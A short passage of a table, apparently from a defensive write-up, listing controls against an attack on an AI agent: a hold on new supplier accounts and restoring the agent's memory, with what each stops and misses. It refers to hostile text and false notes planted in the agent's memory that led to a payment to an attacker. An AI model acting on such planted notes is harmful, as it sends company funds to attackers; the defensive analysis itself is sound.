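| 24-hour hold on new accounts | Has someone confirmed the account with the supplier by phone? | Payment to the attacker after a false change to the ledger | Wrong payments to accounts the company already uses |
| Restoring the agent's memory | Is any hostile text or false note left in its memory? | A second attempt based on a false note | Harm done before the restoration, such as a data leak |
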